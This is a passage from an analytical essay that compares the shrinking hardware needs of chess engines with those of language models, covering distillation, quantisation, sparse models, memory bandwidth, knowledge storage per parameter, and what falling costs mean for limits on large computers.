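**Distillation** means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Stockfish's developers did much the same when they trained its small network on Leela's evaluations. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, distilled its large reasoning model R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. The distilled version scored 62 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 47 for Alibaba's own version. Some of that gain came from extra compute at inference, because the distilled model learned to reason at length before answering.

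Developers of larger models use distillation as well. The American company Thinking Machines used data from other open models, including China's Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase of its model Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It is unclear how much of the open-weight models' progress depends on distillation. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so copying from stronger models is an obvious explanation for how the two companies keep up. However, Interconnects argues that distillation is not the main reason for the progress of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3.

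**Quantisation** stores each parameter with fewer bits, as NNUE does with its 8-bit weights. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only about 15 at roughly 4 bits. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* puts the usual loss at one to three index points. DeepSeek V4 Flash fits on the laptop only because a programmer reduced most of its parameters to about 2 bits, which lowers the score slightly more. The model's published score of 47 comes from the uncompressed version, so its one-point lead over Qwen3.6 27B may disappear on a laptop.

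Sparse models, also called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token. NNUE saves work in a similar way, since a chess move involves only a tiny part of its first layer. To run Llama 3 70B, a computer has to read about 40 gigabytes for every token, so a MacBook that reads 546 gigabytes per second can generate at most about 14 tokens per second, and in practice generates 8 to 12. The same MacBook generates 40 to 60 tokens per second with gpt-oss-120B, which is larger but sparse. Sparse models save time but not memory, because the computer still has to store every parameter.

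**Longer training** improves a small model without making it slower to run. Epoch found that training data per parameter in open-weight models has grown about threefold a year since 2022. Recent models use 20 times more data per parameter than an influential 2022 study recommended for getting the best result from a given amount of training compute. As with chess engines for phones, developers accept this inefficiency so that the finished model needs less computing power to run. Epoch estimates that Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter model from September 2024 took about six times as much training compute as its model of the same size from a year earlier. Some of the progress in small models therefore came from larger training computers, even though the finished models run on the same laptop.

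**Faster chips** have helped data centres more than home computers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Between 2023 and 2026, the MacBook's memory became about 50% faster but no larger. The top gaming card's memory grew from 24 gigabytes on the RTX 4090 to 32 on the RTX 5090.

### How quickly are costs falling?

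The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), which combines prices and test results from Artificial Analysis and Epoch. Epoch AI separately found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least threefold a year.

Prices are an indirect measure of computing because they also fall when companies compete harder or chips become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* names both as causes of falling prices, alongside better algorithms.

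The compute needed for training has fallen at a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method, a statistical analysis of how capability scores rose with training compute that attributes the remaining improvement to software. If a model takes 10^25 operations to train, an equally capable one would take about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later. In chess, better software between 2013 and 2021 had the same effect as a 32-fold increase in computing power, or about 1.5-fold a year, though that figure measures the compute used to play rather than to train.

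Some estimates are much higher. One estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls about 60-fold each year, a trend called "catch-up" progress. Critics object that training compute is no longer a good measure of how much computation a model requires. A reasoning model may need less training but use far more computation on every question. Counting only the final training run also leaves out the compute used to train any larger model that developers distilled the final model from.

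All these estimates depend on knowing how much compute companies used to train their models. Epoch marks its training figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative and lists none for most of the newest closed models. If outsiders have overestimated how fast training compute grew, they have also attributed some gains to compute that came from software.

### Do better algorithms help small models as much?

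Much of the measured progress in training may apply only to large training runs. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much worse the models became. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, and the total was still less than 100-fold after they added others from published research.

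Most of the missing progress came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers, whose advantage grows with training compute. Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as an old one in a small experiment, and the advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. In a run 10,000 times larger, the new method would be 32 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to large runs and could account for a roughly 6,900-fold gain.

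Someone training a model on a home computer therefore may not get the sixfold yearly gain seen at the frontier. Christiano's two-way test for chess engines checks for the same effect. The finding applies to the computing used for training, not to the machine that later runs the model, since a company can use a large cluster to train a model that fits on a phone.

### Twelve years in chess, months in AI

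The lags for language models are far shorter than the delays in chess:

| Earlier system | Later system | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Deep Fritz on a desktop PC, 2006 | 9 years |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Pocket Fritz 4 on a phone, 2009 | 12 years |
| Best language models | Models on one gaming GPU, 2025 | 6–12 months |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Gemma 4 E4B on a phone, 2026 | 23 months, on one programming test |

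The chess figures measure how long it took to reach one fixed level, roughly that of the human world champion. Epoch's lag is an average over many levels, because the best language models kept improving during the study. Once a phone could beat the best human chess players, it had reached the fixed level, but language models on a home computer could stay six months behind the best ones indefinitely.

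Chess on phones can also be compared with the best PC programs of the time. Pocket Fritz 4 probably played at a rating of about 2800 in 2009, while Rybka had reached 2902 on a PC in 2006. If those ratings are comparable, the phone was more than three years behind the best PC programs. That lag is much shorter than 12 years, but still several times as long as the lag between the best language models and those that run on a gaming GPU.

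## Do board games predict how little hardware general AI will need?

Board games suggest that an AI ability that first needs a huge computer will later run on a much smaller one, but they are a poor guide to how small. Stockfish's 2020 network takes up about 21 megabytes. A general model needs gigabytes to store what it learned in training, and it has to read much of that from memory for every word it generates. A chess engine on a phone can beat the best human players, but it would usually lose a match to the same engine on a much faster machine. The risk from AI on cheap hardware therefore depends partly on whether it faces people or AI on faster machines.

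### The case for expecting small machines

Some people hope that governments can prevent dangerous AI by monitoring or restricting the largest computers. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that this is more plausible if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, needs thousands of high-end GPUs to run than if it can run on far less hardware.

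The history of chess supports the second possibility. IBM needed 480 custom chips to beat the world champion, but with better programs a phone was enough. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke argues that an AGI might likewise take enormous computing power to build and then run on many fairly slow machines. He expects, based on chess, that future algorithms will get 100 to 1,000 times more out of today's hardware.

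On this view, limits on large computers only buy time. Suppose a government caps training runs at 1/*F* of the computation that a dangerous ability needs today, and the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year. The cap stops working after

t = log F / log g years

If the requirement falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a cap set at a hundredth of today's requirement would last about 2.6 years, and one at a thousandth about 3.9 years. If the requirement fell only threefold a year, the caps would last 4.2 and 6.3 years.

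Costs have fallen quickly outside games too. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because hardware got cheaper and algorithms improved (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

Even after a gain in Hippke's range of 100 to 1,000 times, a system that needs 1,000 data-centre GPUs would still need between one and ten. Hippke expected the gains to run out on very slow machines and said, for example, that no algorithm could drive a car using an Atari. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* looks for a safe hardware limit between a Commodore 64, a 1982 home computer that almost certainly could not run a dangerous AGI, and the ten fastest supercomputers, which almost certainly could. Nobody has a formula for that limit like the one nuclear engineers use to calculate how much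 uranium is safe to keep in one place.

### How well do general models play chess?

General models play chess much worse than Stockfish does on a phone, and they use far more computation. One public leaderboard tests language models against engines with known ratings on the website Lichess. In early December 2026 it gave these ratings:

| Player | Where it can run | Games | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
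| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | Data centre | 13 | 2243 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Data centre | 61 | 1996 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | Data centre | 11 | 1867 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023 | Data centre | 118 | 1643 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | Laptop with 128 GB of memory | 52 | 681 |
| Random legal moves | Anything | 2,003 | 400 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into a 32-billion-parameter model | Gaming graphics card | 35 | −265 |

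A model can rate below the random player because it forfeits the game if it twice proposes an illegal move.

The leaderboard converts Gemini's rating to about 2130 on the human scale. Stockfish on a current phone would be rated very roughly 3300 to 3700 on the engine scale. If the two scales matched, Gemini would score at most about one point in 800 games against Stockfish.

These ratings vary from test to test. OpenAI's o3 has a rating of 1334 on this leaderboard. *LLM CHESS* (2025) put it at about 758 at low reasoning effort, against weakened versions of the engine Dragon 1. The organisers of a Kaggle tournament estimated its human rating at 1686, according to Chessdom. Gemini 3.1 Pro has 2178 here, but Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that a different leaderboard gave it 1869 in April. None of these figures is close to Stockfish's.

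Chess engines evaluate millions of positions per second, while language models use pattern recognition to consider far fewer, as Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, explains. Looking at fewer positions doesn't save computation if each step is expensive. A model with 27 billion parameters that uses all of them does at least 27 billion multiplications to write one token. With the same number of operations, Stockfish's 2020 network could evaluate

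27,000,000,000 / 18,464 ≈ 1.5 million positions

A phone searching a million positions per second would take about a second and a half to do as much arithmetic as the language model does to write one token. If the model wrote 20,000 tokens before choosing a move, the phone could search for eight hours with the same amount of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) allows models up to a million tokens per position, equivalent to 17 days of searching on the phone. When Epoch introduced the test that December, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. Five human players, most of them rated between 1700 and 2400, solved 40% to 75% of the samples they tried.

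The comparison is somewhat unfair, because chess is a tiny part of what a general model learns. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a language model that was trained only on chess and reached an estimated rating of 2630, so the type of network is not the main obstacle.

A general model can also use a specialised program. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a model with four billion parameters that includes a network from Leela Chess Zero. Queen is rated 2697 with Leela's network, but only 514 without it, and it lost all 32 games it played that way. A small general model on a phone could get similar help by running Stockfish, but this only works for abilities that someone has already put into a small program.

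General models are improving quickly at chess even without such help. The leaderboard lists o3, released in April 2025, at $1.63 per game. Gemini 4 Carbon, released 19 months later, is rated about 900 points higher and costs 35 cents per game.

### Can general AI practise as easily as a game program?

A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules decide who won each one. Most other work has no simulator like this. It may take years to find out whether a medical treatment or a business plan worked, and even then people may disagree about the result. If this kind of practice made small game programs possible, the hardware needed for general AI may not shrink in the same way.

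Mathematics and programming are closer to games. A proof checker can verify every step of a proof, and a computer can run tests on code in seconds. Developers can therefore train models on huge numbers of problems without people marking the answers. But a proof checker can't judge which theorems are worth proving, and code can pass its tests and still be badly designed.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tested how well general models use a simulator. Each model had an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War and could test it in practice games. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the strongest opponents. This may be partly because better models choose to practise more. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games against three of the top human-written programs, although their developers had far more than an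 hour.

If practice matters this much, AI should work on small machines first in subjects where answers can be checked quickly and reliably. But small models have also improved at answering science questions, which have correct answers but no simulator to practice in.

### How much room does knowledge take?

A model has to store any fact it can't work out. A founding year, for example, could be any of about 500 years, so storing it takes about nine bits (2^9 = 512), however well the model reasons.

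Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial collections of facts and measured how much they could recall. The models stored at most about two bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter was stored in eight bits. At that rate, a model with seven billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

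Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random data, which contain no patterns, so a model could only memorise them. The two experiments measured slightly different things, but together they give a plausible range:

| Parameters | Knowledge at 2 bits each | Knowledge at 3.6 bits each |
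|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, small enough for a phone | 1.0 GB | 1.8 GB |
| 27 billion, small enough for a gaming graphics card | 6.8 GB | 12.2 GB |
| 750 billion, needing a data centre or many graphics cards | 188 GB | 338 GB |

These are upper limits because a real model also needs parameters for language and reasoning. Storing parameters at four bits or fewer may also reduce how much they can hold. Morris and colleagues tested models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

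Better training does not seem to have raised the limit. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions, from well-known facts to very obscure ones. Li then estimated how much scores on this and other tests had improved each month among models of the same size:

| Test | Mainly measures | Monthly gain at the same size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 1.99 |
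| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 0.58 |
| Li's questions | Facts | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | Facts | 0.03 |

At these rates, a model of a given size gains about 24 points a year on GPQA-Diamond and about one point a year on Li's questions. The gain on Li's questions is too small to distinguish from no progress. Some of the gain on GPQA-Diamond probably comes from models reasoning for longer, which uses more computation instead of more memory. The SimpleQA figure is based on only ten models.

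Sparse models don't avoid this limit. Li found that a sparse model's total number of parameters predicted its knowledge better than the number it used per token.

Small models can look facts up instead. A phone can search the web or documents in its own storage. Li cites earlier research in which models with access to documents answered questions about obscure subjects that they could not answer from memory. Looking things up works less well when a model lacks the knowledge to search for the right thing. A chemist who remembers an obscure reaction may see that it solves a new problem, but one who has never heard of it has no reason to search for it. Web searches also leave records, which matters if the user is trying to avoid detection.

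Chess engines search so well that they hardly need endgame tables, which let them look up results instead of calculating them. General models may depend more on stored knowledge, because calculation alone can't produce a date or a measurement.

### Can a phone read a large model fast enough?

A phone may be unable to run a large model at a useful speed even if the model fits, because it has to read the parameters from memory again for every token. If the model uses all of its 27 billion parameters, at four bits each, that is

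27 billion × 4 / 8 = 13.5 gigabytes

If the phone reads 60 gigabytes per second, it can generate at most 60 / 13.5 = 4.4 tokens per second. Faster phone memory, with 9.6 billion transfers per second over a 64-bit connection, has a theoretical maximum of 76.8 gigabytes per second, which raises the limit to 5.7 tokens per second.

Sparse models would be much faster:

| Model | Memory needed at 4 bits | Read per token | Tokens per second at 60 GB/s | Time for 20,000 tokens |
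|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, all used | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 4.4 | 75 minutes |
| 4 billion parameters, all used | 2 GB | 2 GB | 30 | 11 minutes |
| 35 billion parameters, 3 billion used | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 40 | 8 minutes |
| 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion used | 58.5 GB | 2.6 GB | 24 | 14 minutes |

These are the best possible times, and they leave out the memory a model needs for the text so far. The two sparse models would be fast enough for many uses, but neither fits in the 12 or 16 gigabytes of many high-end phones.

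Chess engines largely avoid this problem. After an ordinary move, Stockfish's 2020 network reads only about two kilobytes of weights from its large first layer, and its other layers are small enough to stay in the processor's cache. Language model developers can also reduce the amount of weight data read per token, either by making models sparse or by using speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens and the larger model checks them all in a single pass.

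A data-centre server can also read a model's parameters once and use them to write tokens for many users at the same time, whereas a phone with one user has to do the whole read for each token. An H100, a data-centre GPU, reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second, roughly 56 times as fast as the phone in the table. If better algorithms cut an AGI's needs from 1,000 such GPUs to one, the top of Hippke's range, a phone would still be far too slow to match that GPU's speed.

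Hippke saw that neural-network chess engines ran poorly on old machines, and concluded that if AGI depends on hardware that older machines lack, there is less overhang until manufacturers have produced enough of the new hardware.

### Long tasks and many copies

An engine can choose a strong chess move in seconds, and a whole game needs only a few dozen moves. General AI is most useful, and probably most dangerous, when it can work on a task for hours or days. A task that requires a model to write ten million tokens would take 26 days at 4.4 tokens per second and almost three days at 40. Several phones could divide the task only if its parts didn't depend on one another.

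A slow program can still be useful. A fraudster may not care whether it takes an hour or a night to write a convincing message. The time also falls as models improve, because a better model may need fewer tokens and have fewer mistakes to correct.

Running many copies at once is harder on consumer hardware. Running 1,000 copies of a model takes roughly 1,000 phones or access to a data centre. A gaming graphics card can use each read of the parameters for several copies, but it soon runs out of memory for the text each copy is working on. Limits on large computers could therefore restrict how much work one person can have AI do, even once a single copy can run at home.

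### Was chess a typical case?

Chess may give a misleading picture because researchers study it for its long, steady record. A reader raised this objection with Christiano in the discussion of *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, arguing that a long history implies unusually slow progress. Chess programs improved through many small tricks specific to chess. In some other fields, a single discovery has cut the computation needed by an enormous factor. In others, the algorithms have barely changed and almost all the progress has come from faster computers.

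Christiano agreed that board games attracted researchers early because there was an obvious simple way to start. But he knew of very few sudden leaps on problems that people already cared about, and he thought machine learning also advanced through many small tricks. He thought the main advantage of chess was its consistent measure of performance, whereas image recognition researchers kept moving on to harder tasks. To address the selection problem, he suggested studying more fields, such as factoring large numbers and finding values that make a logical formula true. Grace's 2013 study had already covered both.

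Using chess as the example probably affects how quickly we expect general AI to reach small machines more than whether we expect it to. If chess was unusually slow, general AI should get there sooner. Language models have reached home computers within months of the best models, compared with nine years for chess.

A second selection effect works the other way. The best-known examples are games whose programs did become small or cheap to train. Dota 2 gets less attention in this argument, and nobody has reported training a program as strong as OpenAI Five on a few graphics cards. A fair sample would include such games, along with everyday tasks like driving that still need powerful computers.

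### Does the danger depend on a fixed level or a lead?

Even if general AI's hardware needs fall exactly as they did for chess, cheap hardware will give its owner a fixed level of ability, not the best available. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training: an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets everyone get more for the same money, so the largest spenders can stay ahead. Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had already described the same two effects for methods that need less data.

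Suppose an ability costs $1 billion to train today. If algorithms need six times less computation each year and hardware becomes twice as cost-effective every two years, the cost falls about 8.5-fold a year:

| Time from now | Cost of today's ability | What $1 billion then buys, at today's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $1 billion | $1 billion of training |
| 2.2 years | $10 million | $100 billion |
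| 5.4 years | $10,000 | $100 trillion |

A medium-sized company could afford to train a model with this ability in about two years and a hobbyist in about five, but by then the largest developer would have something much better. The hobbyist might have to wait longer, because some improvements in algorithms help only large training runs. Neither would have to wait if the developer published the model's parameters, just as people can run Stockfish on their phones without training it themselves.

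In chess, Stockfish on a current phone would score about 95% or more against Magnus Carlsen, if engine and human rating scales match. That is enough for a tournament cheat, who only needs to beat a person. But Stockfish on the phone would be 170 to 560 rating points weaker than on a machine 50 times faster, and would score between 4% and 27% against it.

Some dangerous uses of AI are similar. Pilz and colleagues point out that if a model can help someone design a toxic substance, a much better model may still be unable to find a cure. The risk then depends on when the ability becomes widely available, not on how far ahead the best developers are.

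In computer security, a lead can protect people because defenders with stronger models may find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Defenders can also run more copies and search more code. But an update fixes a flaw only on the machines where owners install it, so attackers can keep using an older model with information about the flaw to attack everyone else.

A lead can also disappear when a task reaches what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, the point beyond which better performance brings little benefit. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so today's largest developers have almost no advantage at that task. Chess is moving in the same direction, since the strongest engines often draw from balanced openings. But in direct competition such as stock trading, even a small lead can be very profitable.

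Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Those developers will usually discover dangerous abilities first, which gives governments and companies time to build defences. Such oversight would miss dangerous programs that never needed much computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth as many as GPT-3. A graphics card sustaining 100 trillion operations per second could perform that many in under 12 days. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people develop biological weapons.

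### What evidence would settle the question?

The comparison with games would look stronger if models of a fixed size kept catching up on long tasks as well as on short tests. To test this, researchers could take each year's best model that fits on one gaming card, give it work that takes a skilled person a day, and record its success rate and how long it takes. The model should have access to a search engine, because a small model would need to look up what it can't store. If a model with under 30 billion parameters matched the best models of 2026 on such work by 2028, there would be little reason to expect general AI to stay in data centres.

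Chess is a smaller test of how little hardware general AI will need. gpt-oss-120B, which can run on a laptop, has a chess rating of 681. If a general model of the same size reached 2200 without an engine or special chess training, it would show that better training can fit a skill into a small model even when developers aren't aiming for that skill.

The comparison with board games would look weaker if small models stopped improving at a certain size. They might keep getting better at science questions but stop improving at day-long tasks, or they might need so many more tokens that each task took no less computation. The comparison would also look weaker if small models improved only while developers could train them on the output of much larger ones, because a limit on the largest computers would then slow progress on home machines too.

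None of these results would show whether a lead protects people. To find that out, researchers would have to measure how often attackers using home models succeed against defenders using the newest ones, and how that rate changes when the defenders are slow to install updates.
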